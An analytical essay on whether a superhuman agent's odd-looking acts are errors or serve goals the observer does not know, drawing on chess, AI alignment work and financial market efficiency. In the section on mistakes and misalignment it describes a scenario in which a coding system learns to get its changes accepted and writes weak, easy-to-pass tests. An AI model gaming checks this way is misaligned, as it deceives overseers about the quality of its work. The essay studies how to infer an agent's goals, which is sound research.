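# Telling a superhuman agent's errors apart from goals the observer does not know

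## What it takes to call an agent's act an error

When a very capable agent does something that looks foolish, it may have made a mistake, or it may be pursuing a goal that observers haven't thought of. Financial economists have debated this question about stock markets for decades, and AI safety researchers now face it with systems that outperform their supervisors. The evidence on either side ranges from price data to mathematical proofs, and all of it depends on what counts as an error.

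A chess program far stronger than the person watching it leaves a knight where its opponent can take it, and nothing on the board seems to make up for the loss. The observer would call this a blunder if a beginner did it, but it's harder to say whether the program has made a mistake.

Whether a chess program's move is a blunder depends on its goal, the information it had, and the other moves available. In losing chess, where the first player to get rid of all their pieces wins, giving up a knight for nothing is often a good move. In ordinary chess, a program may give up a knight because its stored table of solved endgames shows a win that no human would find. And if every other legal move leads to the program being checkmated, the move that loses only a knight is the best one.

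### Goals, policies and planners

An agent's *goal* is its ranking of outcomes, such as a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. Researchers write it mathematically as a reward function or a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. A *policy* is the rule that determines what the agent does in every situation. A chess program's policy covers every position it could meet, including those that never came up in a game.

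The *planner* is the process, good or bad, that turns an agent's goal into its policy. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), write the planner as a function *p* that takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. All of the agent's skill and biases are part of *p*. They had humans in mind, but the definition isn't specific to people. An observer who sees enough of the agent's moves may work out its policy, but cannot observe the goal or the planner directly.

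Most decisions have uncertain results, so people usually judge them by *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose that giving up the knight leads to a win 70% of the time, a draw 10% and a loss 20%, while protecting it leads to a win 40% of the time, a draw 55% and a loss 5%. If a win scores one point and a draw half a point, giving up the knight is worth 0.75 and protecting it 0.675, so the program should give it up. But if this is the last game of a match and the program needs only a draw, a draw is as good as a win. The values then become 0.80 and 0.95, and giving up the knight is a clear error. An observer who doesn't know the match score can't tell whether the move is an error.

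*Human irrationality* (2021) formalizes this standard. It defines a person as irrational if, for at least one possible goal, their planner returns a policy with a lower expected value than the best one. Oddly, this means a planner that plays perfectly when its goal is to win but fails when its goal is to lose counts as irrational, even if nobody ever gives it the second goal. A flaw in a planner is therefore different from an error in an act, and an agent can have the flaw for years without it causing an error.

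The observer can identify only an *apparent error*, an act that looks worse than an available alternative when judged by the goal the observer attributes to the agent.

### Six explanations of an apparent error

The plainest explanation is a *real error*, meaning that the program was trying to win and could have found a better move but missed it. Another is that the program had a *goal the observer doesn't know about*. Perhaps its owner set it to keep games close so that paying customers come back. A third is that it acted on *information the observer lacks*, such as the table of solved endgames.

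People tend to underrate how many of an agent's apparent errors can come from *the observer's own misjudgement*. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed 308 cases from six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in which a language model's answer had been marked wrong. In 194 of them, the question or the official answer was faulty. In another 95, the model was correct but the grader marked it wrong. One grader gave zero to a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the answer key gave the same quantity as (√6/18)*P*. The model itself had made an error in the remaining 19 cases, about 6%.

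That 6% is not a general rate, because on four of the six benchmarks the physicists looked only at questions where the grader had rejected all of the model's attempts. This selects for questions with faulty answer keys as well as hard ones. On the other two benchmarks, they had no way to count grading mistakes. Still, the questions had definite answers, and experts had written many of them. The audit also worked only because the auditors could do the physics themselves. An observer far less capable than the agent has no such auditors to call on.

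The agent may also have run into *limits on its options or its computation*. The observer's favourite alternative may not have been open to it, because a rule forbade it or the tools weren't there. Or the agent may have run out of time to think. The essay *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* sets up maximising expected utility as the standard for decisions and then concedes that on most real problems no one can do the full calculation. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) describes what a sensible agent does instead, under the name of rational metareasoning. The agent chooses which computation *c* to run so as to maximise

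max*ₐ* E[*u*(*x*)] − cost(*c*),

where *u*(*x*) is the value of outcome *x*, the expectation uses the probabilities that computation *c* yields, and the maximum runs over the available actions *a*. Thinking longer improves the first term and raises the second. At some point another minute of thought costs more than the errors it would prevent, and the agent stops, knowing it will sometimes be wrong. A whole line of research on people takes this view. *More Than Irrational* (2025), which models agents with limited memory, describes human irrationality as the product of rational methods running on bounded resources. Is an act like this an error? Against a player with unlimited time, yes. Against the best that anyone could do with that memory and that clock, perhaps not.

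The last explanation is *bad luck after a good decision*. A bet with a 90% chance of winning £100 and a 10% chance of losing £100 has an expected value of £80. Anyone offered it should normally take it, though one time in ten that decision will look like a mistake. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points to the law of negligence, where an act is judged by what the person could have known at the time, not by its outcome.

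As the agent gets better, some of these explanations become more likely and others less. Real errors that the observer could have spotted become rarer. Limits on computation also matter less, at least on problems the observer can follow, but a rule or a missing tool constrains a strong agent as much as a weak one. The observer becomes more likely to lack relevant information or to misjudge the act, because a stronger agent finds more reasons that the observer can't follow. Bad luck still occurs and accounts for a larger share of the remaining bad results, although a better forecaster will anticipate some of it.

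As an agent becomes more capable, an odd-looking move can become more likely to serve a goal the observer doesn't know, simply because the agent makes fewer real errors. Greater ability is not in itself evidence that the agent wants something strange. In an invented example, 100 odd-looking moves include 60 blunders, 30 good moves the observer misread, and 10 moves that serve an unknown goal. If the blunders fall to 2 and nothing else changes, 42 odd-looking moves remain, and the share serving an unknown goal rises from 10% to 24%, though nobody has learned anything about the agent's goals. In practice, misreadings would also increase, which would offset some of that rise. A capable agent also has more ways to pursue any goal it has, and the observer will recognise fewer of them.

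### Efficiency relative to an observer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the early writers on AI risk, calls an agent *efficient* relative to you, within some domain, if it "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance". The definition, from his entry *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, has one part about beliefs and one about actions.

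*Epistemic efficiency* means that you can't predict which way the agent's estimates will be off. A superintelligence needn't know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but you shouldn't be able to say beforehand that it will guess 10% too high, because the agent could follow the same reasoning and would correct its estimate. Yudkowsky's model for this is the price of heavily traded shares, which is often wrong, though hardly anyone can reliably say in which direction.

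An agent is *instrumentally efficient* in a domain if its strategy there always does at least as well, "under its own preferences", as the best one you can think of.

Both parts are hard to satisfy. The agent must be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any the observer has, and to search at least as wide a range of strategies. Something must also correct the errors that are known. Arbital gives the example of a company whose share price jumps when it fires its chief executive. Many traders had known for years that keeping this person was a mistake, but it continued because they could not profit from correcting it.

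A modest lead in skill doesn't make an agent efficient. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky's later co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with chess. Someone moderately better than you will usually beat you but will sometimes make blunders that you correctly identify. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, is so much better that if one of his moves looks bad to you, you should recheck your own analysis. Carlsen is efficient relative to most players but not relative to Stockfish, a leading chess program.

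Yudkowsky uses efficiency to reason about acts that look wrong. His example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose somebody predicts that it will follow strategy X, but you can think of a strategy Y that would make more paperclips. If the maximiser is efficient relative to you, you should expect it not to use X. If it does use X, either Y has a flaw you missed or X is better than it looks.

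A thought experiment in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on predicting agents cleverer than oneself, shows how much this judgment depends on prior belief about the agent. Suppose you play chess against Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov, and before each of its turns you write down how likely you think each possible move is. Now replace it with "RandomBlue", which picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. On every turn, you have exactly the same expectations about the next move from either opponent. Suppose the opponent then plays a move you had thought very unlikely. You should expect to lose sooner if Deep Blue played it, since Deep Blue rated it above all the moves you expected and presumably had a reason, but to win sooner if RandomBlue did. You can't tell from the board which opponent you are facing.

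Surprising people also doesn't prove that an agent is skilled. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* allows for an agent that is less competent than people overall but keeps surprising them because it searches a part of the problem that they handle badly.

The paperclip inference allows two explanations, a flawed Y or a better X, but a real agent might also not be a paperclip maximiser. Yudkowsky rules this out in the example by stipulating the goal, but a real agent's goal isn't given. Instrumental efficiency holds "under its own preferences", so an observer must already know what the agent prefers to check whether the agent is efficient. If the observer's strategy plainly beats the agent's, that refutes only the combined claim that the agent is efficient *and* has the goal the observer had in mind. A defender of the agent's competence can always reject that goal and still maintain that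 the agent is efficient. Economists face the same difficulty, known as the joint hypothesis problem, because every test of market efficiency also tests an assumption about what investors want.

The inference is safe when somebody knows the goal from another source, as with a program whose makers built it to win at chess. When the agent's goals are unknown, the same inference can make any blunder look like evidence of hidden wisdom.

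Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a different complaint in the comments under Arbital's entry. He had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that rely on epistemic efficiency, which he thought was sufficient for many interesting things but necessary for almost none of them. Efficiency roughly means being smarter than people in every way, while most discussions concern systems that are smarter in some ways. Christiano did not think the safety problem changes in kind when the last human advantage disappears. If anything, he thought that assuming an agent is smarter in every way makes the problem easier.

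Yudkowsky replied that efficiency is very plausible given enough raw cognitive power, and that market prices and game-playing programs are understandable precedents. The concept also provides a short answer to anyone who predicts that a powerful AI will pursue a goal by one means when a human could achieve it better by another. And it separates serious superintelligences from weaker things that people class with them, such as corporations. But he granted that efficiency "is often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered". Similarly, Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists efficiency relative to humanity as a sufficient but not necessary condition for several advanced abilities.

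Christiano has the stronger argument about apparent errors. An agent with uneven abilities may be efficient relative to its observer at chess or algebra but far from efficient at running a shop. The observer has reason to distrust their own judgement in the first two domains and much less reason in the third, and they can't tell which kind of domain a given act belongs to just from knowing that the agent is superhuman.

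### Mistake and misalignment

AI developers make a related practical distinction between mistakes and misalignment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines *misalignment* as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the intent of its developers. A harmful output is a *mistake* if the system didn't know it would lead to harm that the developers didn't intend.

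Whether a harmful output is a mistake depends on whether the system knows the reason for it, and the paper defines "know" broadly. A system knows the reason if that reason lies in the system or its training, where the system could in principle predict it. The system doesn't have to be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to identify it. A reason that lies only in the outside world doesn't count as known, so a joke about death is a mistake if the AI system is unaware that the user is at a funeral.

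This distinction is not the same as the one between errors and unknown goals. A mistake in this sense needn't be an error of judgement, since the system with the joke may have decided well given the information it had. The DeepMind paper also counts a lending system as misaligned if it turns down too many applicants from minority groups because some part of it responds to their minority status, even though such a system may have no hidden aim.

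In one of the paper's scenarios, a coding system learns the goal of getting its changes accepted, although its developers wanted good code. It writes efficient code along with mediocre tests that are easy to pass. The tests are well chosen for the system's actual goal, but a reviewer who wrongly assumes that its goal is good code would see them as an error that more training should fix.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) offers a rule for sorting such cases in AI agents that operate computers. Its evaluators read the agent's reasoning trace, the text the model writes while working towards an action, and judge whether the agent planned the harm or caused it by accident while pursuing something harmless. They label the accidents "general mistakes", which a more capable agent should avoid. The rule is reliable only to the extent that the trace records the agent's reasoning accurately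 and completely.

Harm alone doesn't show whether an agent's act was an error. Großmann argues that unless someone specifies the intention before the outcome is known, almost any harm can later pass for "unintended", and misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation for failure. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. That might have been perfectly aligned with the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later did great damage to society, a test based on outcomes would retroactively classify the system that invented them as misaligned.

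Some consistent departures from the best policy are neither mistakes nor misalignment as DeepMind defines them. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* describes a 1985 chess program that moves its queen more often than winning requires, so that an observer might say "It likes to move its queen". The habit is predictable and loses games, but it harms no one, so it meets neither definition. Its regularity also doesn't show that the program wants to move its queen. A program that slightly overrates queen moves as a way of winning could play exactly the same games as one that values queen moves for their own sake and gives up a few wins to make them.

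## Market prices: why an anomaly may be a fault in the pricing model

Share prices raise the same question as the chess program's queen moves. Over decades, shares in certain kinds of company have earned more on average than theory predicted. Investors may be undervaluing those companies, or they may know what the shares earn and still not want them because the shares carry a risk that the theory leaves out. A market isn't an agent, but its prices depend on what investors believe and want, and an economist who sees only the prices has to infer both.

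### The efficient market hypothesis

*Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970) calls a market *efficient* if its prices always "fully reflect" the available information. In theory, traders compete away easy profits. If public news showed that a share was worth more than its price, traders would buy it until the price rose to match. The weak form of the hypothesis covers only the information in past prices, the semi-strong form covers all public information, and the strong form covers private information too. Hardly anyone believes the strictest version. One objection, which Grossman and Stiglitz made in 1980 and *The Efficient Market Hypothesis* (Franzoni, 2026) repeats, is that nobody would pay for research if traders could never profit from it.

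Fama admitted that his definition was too general to test. To check whether a price reflects the news properly, a researcher needs a *pricing model*, an account of the returns that investors require given the risks they dislike. The model enters the test through the *abnormal return*:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected under the pricing model.

If a researcher can predict abnormal returns from information that investors already had, the market fails the test.

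The best-known pricing model is the *capital asset pricing model* (CAPM), which William Sharpe and John Lintner developed in the 1960s. In the CAPM, the only risk that earns a reward is a share's *beta*, which measures how strongly its return moves with the return on the whole market:

expected return = safe rate + beta × (expected market return − safe rate).

Suppose the safe rate is 3%, investors expect 9% from the market, and a group of shares has earned 12% a year on average. If the group's beta is 1, its CAPM return is 9% and the shares have an abnormal return of 3%. If its beta is 1.5, its CAPM return is 12% and the abnormal return is zero. Even if beta is 1, the extra 3% may compensate investors for some other risk that they dislike and beta doesn't measure.

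Fama (1991) wrote in *Efficient Capital Markets* that market efficiency "per se is not testable", because a researcher can only test it together with the hypothesis that the pricing model is right. This is the *joint hypothesis problem*. An *anomaly*, a pattern in returns that the assumed model doesn't explain, is evidence against the two hypotheses together but doesn't show which is wrong.

Fama describes a case from research on company insiders. In 1974 Jaffe found that outsiders could profit from heavy insider trading for up to eight months after news of it became public, which looked like a gross error by the market. But Jaffe had used the CAPM to calculate normal returns, and small companies tend to earn more than the CAPM predicts. In 1986 Seyhun showed that insiders buy relatively more in small companies and sell relatively more in large ones, so the outsiders' profits seem to have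 come from the model underestimating small companies' returns. This still leaves open why small companies earn so much.

People who believe in bubbles and people who defend market efficiency can each explain almost any finding. Shares tend to earn less in the years after prices have been high relative to dividends, and this ratio accounts for about a quarter of the variation in two- to four-year returns. This may be because prices rose irrationally and then fell, or because investors accept lower returns when times are good. In Fama's data with Kenneth French, the forecast returns were hardly ever negative, which seems to count against bubbles. Fama concedes that a believer in bubbles could reply that a bursting bubble may only reduce returns that are usually high. If the forecasts had been negative, a defender of efficiency could have pointed out that pricing models don't require positive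 expected returns.

### The pricing equation

Economists can write any pricing model as a claim about one quantity, the *stochastic discount factor* *m*. This is the weight that investors put on a unit of money in each possible future state. Campbell (2014), in *Empirical Asset Pricing*, derives it from an imaginary market in tickets, each of which pays 1 if a particular state *s* occurs and nothing otherwise. Let *q*(*s*) be the price of the ticket and π(*s*) the probability of the state. An asset that pays *X*(*s*) in each state is just a bundle of these tickets, so its price must be

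*P* = Σ *q*(*s*)*X*(*s*) = Σ π(*s*)*m*(*s*)*X*(*s*) = E[*mX*], where *m*(*s*) = *q*(*s*)/π(*s*).

Dividing by the price gives the pricing equation, E[*mR*] = 1, where *R* is the payoff per unit invested. An investor who plans well buys tickets for each state until another ticket is no longer worth its price. This makes *m* high in states where people are short of money, because an extra unit matters more to them there.

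In a simple example, a boom and a slump are equally likely. A bond costs 1 and pays 1 in both. A share also costs 1, and pays 2 in a boom and 0.5 in a slump. Its average payoff is 1.25, so its expected return is 25%, while the bond's is zero. If investors cared only about average payoffs, the share should cost 1.25, and its price of 1 would be an error.

Now suppose investors value money in a slump twice as much as in a boom, so that *m* is 4/3 in the slump and 2/3 in the boom. The bond is worth ½ × 4/3 + ½ × 2/3 = 1. The share is worth ½ × 4/3 × 0.5 + ½ × 2/3 × 2 = 1. Both prices are right, and the 25% compensates investors for holding something that pays least when they need money most.

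A mistaken belief would produce the same price. Suppose investors value money equally in both states but wrongly believe the slump has a probability of 2/3. They will value the share at 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 2, which is again 1. Campbell gives the general form of this result. A ticket's price depends on the investor's probability for the state multiplied by the value of money in that state, so we can't tell from the price how much of the product is belief and how much is preference.

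Other share prices require other weights, or other mistaken beliefs:

| Share price | Expected return | *m* in a slump | *m* in a boom | Believed slump probability giving the same price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | −34% | 0.13 | 1.87 | 7% |
| 1.25 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1.00 | 25% | 1.33 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 0.60 | 108% | 1.87 | 0.13 | 93% |
| 0.40 | 213% | 2.13 | −0.13 | 107% (impossible) |

At a price of 0.4, the share returns more than the bond in every state. An investor could sell 0.4 of a bond, buy a share with the proceeds, and later owe 0.4 while collecting at least 0.5. Anyone who prefers more money to less would make this trade, however they feel about slumps. The only *m* that fits this price is negative in a boom, which would mean investors would pay to avoid receiving money in that state.

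An *arbitrage* is a trade like this one, which costs nothing, can't lose and may gain. In general, some positive *m* fits a set of prices if and only if those prices allow no arbitrage, a result sometimes called the fundamental theorem of asset pricing. If *m* is positive everywhere, anything that never loses and sometimes pays must have a positive price, so nobody can get it for free. The converse is harder to prove, but it is the half that matters here, because it means that any prices that don't allow arbitrage can be rationalised. In the example, these include every share price between 0.5 and 2. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a parallel result about agents' goals.

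In the two-state world, the prices of the bond and the share at least determine *m* exactly. A third possible state would add a third weight but no new price, so many different sets of weights would fit the two prices. Real markets have far more possible states than assets, so even a researcher who is certain that investors make no errors can't infer their preferences from the prices.

### How strange can investors' preferences be?

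A positive *m* may still be implausible. At a share price of 0.6, investors must value money 14 times as much in a slump as in a boom. Economists often assume that the value of an extra unit of money is proportional to *C*^(−γ), where *C* is spending and γ measures risk aversion. If γ is 2, investors who value money twice as much in a slump spend about 30% less than in a boom, and those who value it 14 times as much spend 73% less. Few investors see their spending fall that far, so anyone who defends the price of 0.6 as rational has to explain why these investors do.

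Lars Peter Hansen and Ravi Jagannathan showed in 1991 how to draw a limit of this kind from returns alone. Campbell gives the simple case. If an asset earns more than the safe rate *R_f*, then by the pricing equation its return must tend to be low when *m* is high, and no two quantities can have a correlation below −1. It follows that

σ(*m*)/E[*m*] ≥ (E[*R*] − *R_f*)/σ(*R*),

where σ is the standard deviation. The right-hand side is the asset's *Sharpe ratio*, its average reward per unit of risk. In the two-state example, the share priced at 1 has an expected return of 25% and a standard deviation of 75%, a Sharpe ratio of one third. The standard deviation of *m* is also one third, the least it could be.

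For the stock market as a whole, Campbell uses a Sharpe ratio of 0.4 and a safe rate of 3%, which imply that *m* averages about 0.97 and has a standard deviation of at least 0.39. But growth in people's total spending varies by only about one percentage point, so γ has to be around 40 in the standard model. An investor with a γ of 40 would give up about 8% of their wealth to avoid a coin toss that would raise or lower it by 10%. Mehra and Prescott drew attention to this mismatch in 1985, and economists call it the *equity premium puzzle*.

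Even a number like 40 did not settle the matter in favour of investor error. Fama answered that high risk aversion "may be a fact", since people live in morbid fear of recessions that barely reduce their spending. Other economists changed the model of preferences. In Constantinides's version, satisfaction depends on how spending compares with what a person is used to, so even a small drop hurts. The bound is still useful because it shows how unusual the preferences proposed by defenders of efficiency must be. Economists can also compare those preferences with how people insure their houses or choose between gambles. An observer of a new kind of agent may have no such record to use.

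### Small and cheap shares

The CAPM did well in its first large tests in the early 1970s, and Fama recalls a "brief euphoric period" when it and market efficiency together seemed enough to describe share returns. But in 1977 Basu found that shares with high earnings relative to their price had higher returns than the CAPM predicted from their betas. In 1981 Banz found the same for shares in small companies. Later studies found it for *value* shares, whose price is low relative to the company's accounting value.

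Beta itself did even worse. For US shares from 1963 to 1990, Fama and French estimated that an extra unit of beta added only 0.12% a month to returns. That was less than half a standard error from zero, so they couldn't tell whether the supposed reward for risk existed.

In 1993 Fama and French responded with a model that has three *factors*, or common sources of movement in returns. They kept the market factor and added the gap in returns between small and large companies and the gap between value shares and expensive "growth" shares. They read the added factors as risks. A company often becomes small and cheap because it is in trouble, and many troubled companies may fail together when business turns bad. Davis, Fama and French (2000) support this reading with evidence that returns on value shares move together more than the market's movements explain, and that these companies' earnings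 and sales do too. An investor can't escape such a risk by holding many different value shares.

Other economists thought the same shares were mispriced. De Bondt and Thaler found in the 1980s that shares that had done worst over three to five years later tended to beat the market, while past winners lagged. They concluded that investors overreact to extreme news. Value shares are often past losers, so overreaction could make them too cheap.

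Adding a factor doesn't settle this dispute, because a factor built from an anomaly will naturally explain some of it. Penman, Zhu and Wang (2022), in *Explaining Return Anomalies with a Two-factor ICAPM Model*, write that researchers either call an anomaly mispricing or add it to the pricing model. "Thus the anomaly disappears", they write of the second practice, which has expanded the standard models from three factors to six. Fama warned of this problem before the three-factor model existed, calling models with unspecified factors "licenses to search the data".

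Kozak, Nagel and Santosh (2018), in *Interpreting Factor Models*, have what I'd call the most damaging objection to the risk reading.

Suppose that investors' enthusiasm for glamorous companies causes all the differences in expected returns, and risk causes none. Clear-headed traders will bet against the mispriced shares. Where the mispricing is unrelated to the main common movements in returns, they can spread their bets, carry almost no risk, and trade until it disappears. The mispricing that moves with a few large factors survives, because betting against it is risky. A model with a few factors will then fit the returns well, even though investor error caused all the differences. Economists should therefore expect the shared movement that Davis and colleagues treat as a sign of risk whether risk or investor error causes the differences in returns.

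In *Mispricing Factors*, Stambaugh and Yuan deliberately built such a model by combining 11 anomalies into two factors meant to capture mispricing, then adding market and size factors. It fitted a large set of anomalies better than well-known four- and five-factor models. Measures of investor sentiment also predicted returns on the mispricing factors. But a good fit alone does not establish whether a model's factors capture mispricing or risk.

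If the factors are risks that investors dislike, shares with more exposure to a factor should earn correspondingly more. Hollstein and Prokopczuk tested this for prominent factor models and found that the estimated reward for exposure was generally far below the factor's own average return. This is evidence against the models as they stand, but not against every risk explanation. *Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing with Unsystematic Risk* (Dello-Preite, Uppal and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that fits returns better than traditional factor models do. Over 70% of the variation in its *m* comes from risks specific to individual assets, which the CAPM assumes investors can diversify away.

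Hindsight can create anomalies too. Franzoni says more than 400 have been published, and describes a 2022 model by Martin and Nagel in which perfectly rational investors would produce many of them. These investors have to learn which of many company characteristics predict profits. Suppose profitability should get a weight of 1, but a careful investor gives it 0.6 based on the evidence so far. An economist who later has the whole record will find that profitable companies were too cheap. Nobody could have known this at the time, so it isn't an error that an observer could have predicted.

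### Roll's critique

Even the evidence against the CAPM is less secure than it looks. The "market" in the model means everything people can invest in, including houses, private businesses and arguably their own future wages, but researchers test the model using a stock index instead. Roll (1977) argued in *A critique of the asset pricing theory's tests* that this makes the tests invalid.

His argument rests on a mathematical equivalence. Expected returns are an exact linear function of betas if and only if the portfolio used to measure the betas is *mean-variance efficient*, meaning that no other portfolio offers a higher expected return for the same variance. A test with a stock index therefore checks only whether that index is mean-variance efficient. The index might be efficient when the true market portfolio is not, or the reverse. A valid test would have to include every asset.

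Stambaugh replied to Roll in 1982 with tests that gave similar results for several stand-ins for the market. Fama took this to mean that Roll's criticism was too strong, though he thought nobody could ever entirely resolve the issue. Fama and French (2004) added in *The Capital Asset Pricing Model* that if a poor stand-in for the market invalidates the tests, it also invalidates most uses of the CAPM, which rely on the same stand-ins. That is a good reason for a company not to set its investment targets with the CAPM, but it doesn't show that investors are making mistakes.

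The betas may also change over time. Campbell explains that the CAPM can hold in every month and still fail in long-run averages, because investors may know things about current risks that economists don't. The dispute over value shares is partly about whether betas change. According to *The Value Premium and the CAPM*, Ang and Chen found in 2005 that the CAPM explains the extra return on value shares between 1926 and 1963. They also argued that if betas can vary, even the years after 1963 offer no reliable evidence against it.

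### Can anyone test efficiency?

Franzoni concludes that researchers can never definitively reject market efficiency. Fama largely agreed, and thought that precise conclusions about how efficient markets are would probably remain impossible. He still saw value in the research. Economists who disagreed about efficiency had come to agree on a long list of facts about returns, many of which they found by watching the CAPM fail. In 2013 he shared the Nobel prize in economics with Hansen and with Robert Shiller, who reads many of the same price movements as bubbles.

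Campbell calls the joint hypothesis as much an opportunity as a problem. If economists assume that investors make no predictable errors, they can use prices to estimate what investors want. Hansen's *generalised method of moments*, published in 1982, does this by searching for the preferences that bring the average pricing errors closest to zero. With 10 groups of shares and 3 variables that might predict their returns, there are 30 averages that should all be zero. A model with two unknowns, such as patience and risk aversion, has little room to fit all 30, so a large remaining mismatch is evidence against the combination of assumed preferences and rational investors. Fama complained that these tests usually reject the combination and often give little idea of which part is wrong.

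In some settings the choice of pricing model hardly matters. When one company bids for another, the target's share price rises by more than 15% on average in the three days around the announcement. A normal return is about 0.04% a day, so even a model wrong by a factor of ten would barely change the result. Fama considered studies of such events the cleanest evidence on market efficiency, and thought they mostly supported it. Other studies are designed to separate mispricing from risk directly. *How (in)efficient is the stock market?* (Li, 2018) does this using the errors in analysts' forecasts.

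Robert Jarrow and Martin Larsson went further in 2012 and argued that some tests of market efficiency need no particular model of what investors want. They call a market efficient if its prices could arise in *some* economy whose investors all use the available information. They prove that this holds exactly when the market contains no arbitrage and no *dominated* asset, one whose payoff investors could match or beat more cheaply by trading other assets. A researcher can look for either without knowing how much investors fear a slump. A share price of 0.4 in the two-state world fails the test whatever investors' preferences are.

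So the claim that efficiency is untestable is too strong, at least under Jarrow and Larsson's definition. But their test is very lenient. A share price of 0.6 passes, even though investors would have to value money in a slump 14 times as much as money in a boom, or put the chance of a slump at 93% when it is really 50%. Small and value shares would normally pass too. They have earned more on average, but they have also had long stretches of poor returns, so buying them was never a sure profit.

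## Market tests that separate mispricing from unknown preferences

Jarrow and Larsson's test detects only prices that no investor who prefers more money to less could accept. Economists found some prices that looked like this in 2000. For ordinary anomalies, where an unusual preference might explain the returns, they have needed other evidence as well, such as what happens after someone publishes the anomaly or what people forecast beforehand.

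### A company worth less than its own shareholding

In early 2000 3Com, a maker of network equipment, owned Palm, which made hand-held computers. On 2 March 3Com sold about 5% of Palm to the public. It planned to give the other 95% to its own shareholders before the end of the year, at 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. An investor who wanted about 150 Palm shares could buy them directly or buy 100 3Com shares. The 3Com shares also came with a stake in 3Com's own profitable business and more than $10 a share in cash and securities.

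Since a share price can't fall below zero, a 3Com share should have cost at least 1.525 times as much as a Palm share. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, describe what happened instead. Palm closed its first day at $95.06, so the Palm shares behind each 3Com share were worth about $145. But 3Com closed at $81.81. The *stub*, the value that these prices imply for everything else 3Com owned, was

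81.81 − 1.525 × 95.06 = −$63.16 a share,

or about −$22 billion for the whole company.

This calculation doesn't need a pricing model. Both purchases lead to the same Palm shares in a slump and in a boom, so investors' fear of a slump can't explain the mismatch. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* wrote about it the next day, yet the stub stayed negative for 47 trading days. Among 18 similar sales between 1996 and 2000, Lamont and Thaler found six with a clearly negative stub, all involving technology companies.

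To profit from the mismatch, a trader would buy 3Com and *short* Palm, which means borrowing Palm shares, selling them and returning the same number later. But Palm shares were very hard to borrow. Only 5% of them traded, and the brokers and institutions that controlled much of this stock had generally agreed not to lend it straight away. 3Com could not legally lend the rest. The stub rose as short sales grew from 19% of the traded shares at the first count to 45% a month later and 148% at the peak in July. Short sales can exceed 100% because whoever buys a borrowed share can lend it again.

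The difficulty of borrowing Palm shares explains why traders didn't correct the price, but not why anyone paid it. Lamont and Thaler point out that however often people lend and re-lend a company's shares, every share the company issued must end up with an owner who doesn't lend it out. At the peak, people held $2.5 billion worth of Palm shares without earning a lending fee, even though they could have bought Palm more cheaply through 3Com.

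Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024) argue in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles* that the prices were rational because investors who owned Palm shares directly could lend them, while those who owned them through 3Com could not. In their data from a large broker, the lending fee was about 25% a year in April and 50% after 9 May. When they use option prices to remove the value of future fees from Palm's price, the stub on 16 March becomes +$7.35.

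3Com might also have cancelled its plan. Cherkes and colleagues cite a study of 84 negative stubs in which prices failed to converge in 30% of cases. On 8 May 3Com announced that it would distribute its Palm shares in July. Until then, option prices had implied a lending fee of about 28% a year for the period from August to November. Afterwards the implied fee was about zero, as it should be if traders expected Palm shares to be plentiful by August. This is good evidence that professional traders understood the situation.

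It's harder to defend the buyers who never lent their shares. Using prices from 21 March, Cherkes and colleagues show that these buyers would be rational if they thought the rest of 3Com was worth $4 a share, the plan had a 70% chance of going ahead, and its failure would destroy 57% of the value of what 3Com held. With the closing prices from Palm's first day, the same formula requires failure to destroy about 150% of that value, which is impossible. To be rational at those prices, even buyers who expected failure to destroy all of the value would have had to put the plan's chances below 55%.

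Lamont and Thaler also argue that anyone who bought a Palm share on 17 March and didn't lend it overpaid, whatever 3Com did next. That day, an investor could use options to get the same gains and losses as a share held until November, for 23% less than the share cost. Lamont traded on some of these option prices and made money, though he and Thaler suspect the market was too small for large trades.

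Even this case depends on an assumption about goals. Lamont and Thaler count an investor who buys a share because of its name as irrational, even if the pleasure is worth the extra cost to the investor. That makes sense in a study of financial markets, but someone who simply wanted to own a piece of Palm made no error by their own standards. It is hard to believe that such people held most of the $2.5 billion, though prices alone can't rule it out.

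### Why known errors last

Shorting Palm was an unusually safe bet for anyone who could borrow the shares. A trader who shorts technology shares and buys oil shares, thinking the first are too expensive compared with the second, takes more risk. The trader faces the joint hypothesis problem with their own money at stake, since the difference in price may reflect a risk they overlooked. Even if they are right about the prices, they may lose money when peace in the Middle East makes oil cheaper. The mispricing may also grow before it shrinks, and the trader may have to close the position at a loss.

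Economists call these obstacles *limits to arbitrage*. They affect overpriced shares more than underpriced ones, because anyone can buy an underpriced share but many investors can't or won't short an overpriced one. We should therefore expect more overpricing than underpricing. Consistent with this, Stambaugh and Yuan found that, in their model, the shares that anomalies mark as overpriced respond about twice as strongly to the mispricing factors as those they mark as underpriced.

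Limits to arbitrage also make it hard to separate error from risk. If other investors' moods can move prices for years, a clear-headed trader faces a risk from those moods and will want a reward for bearing it. The return on a mispriced share may then be partly a correction of someone's mistake and partly compensation for the risk of betting on that correction.

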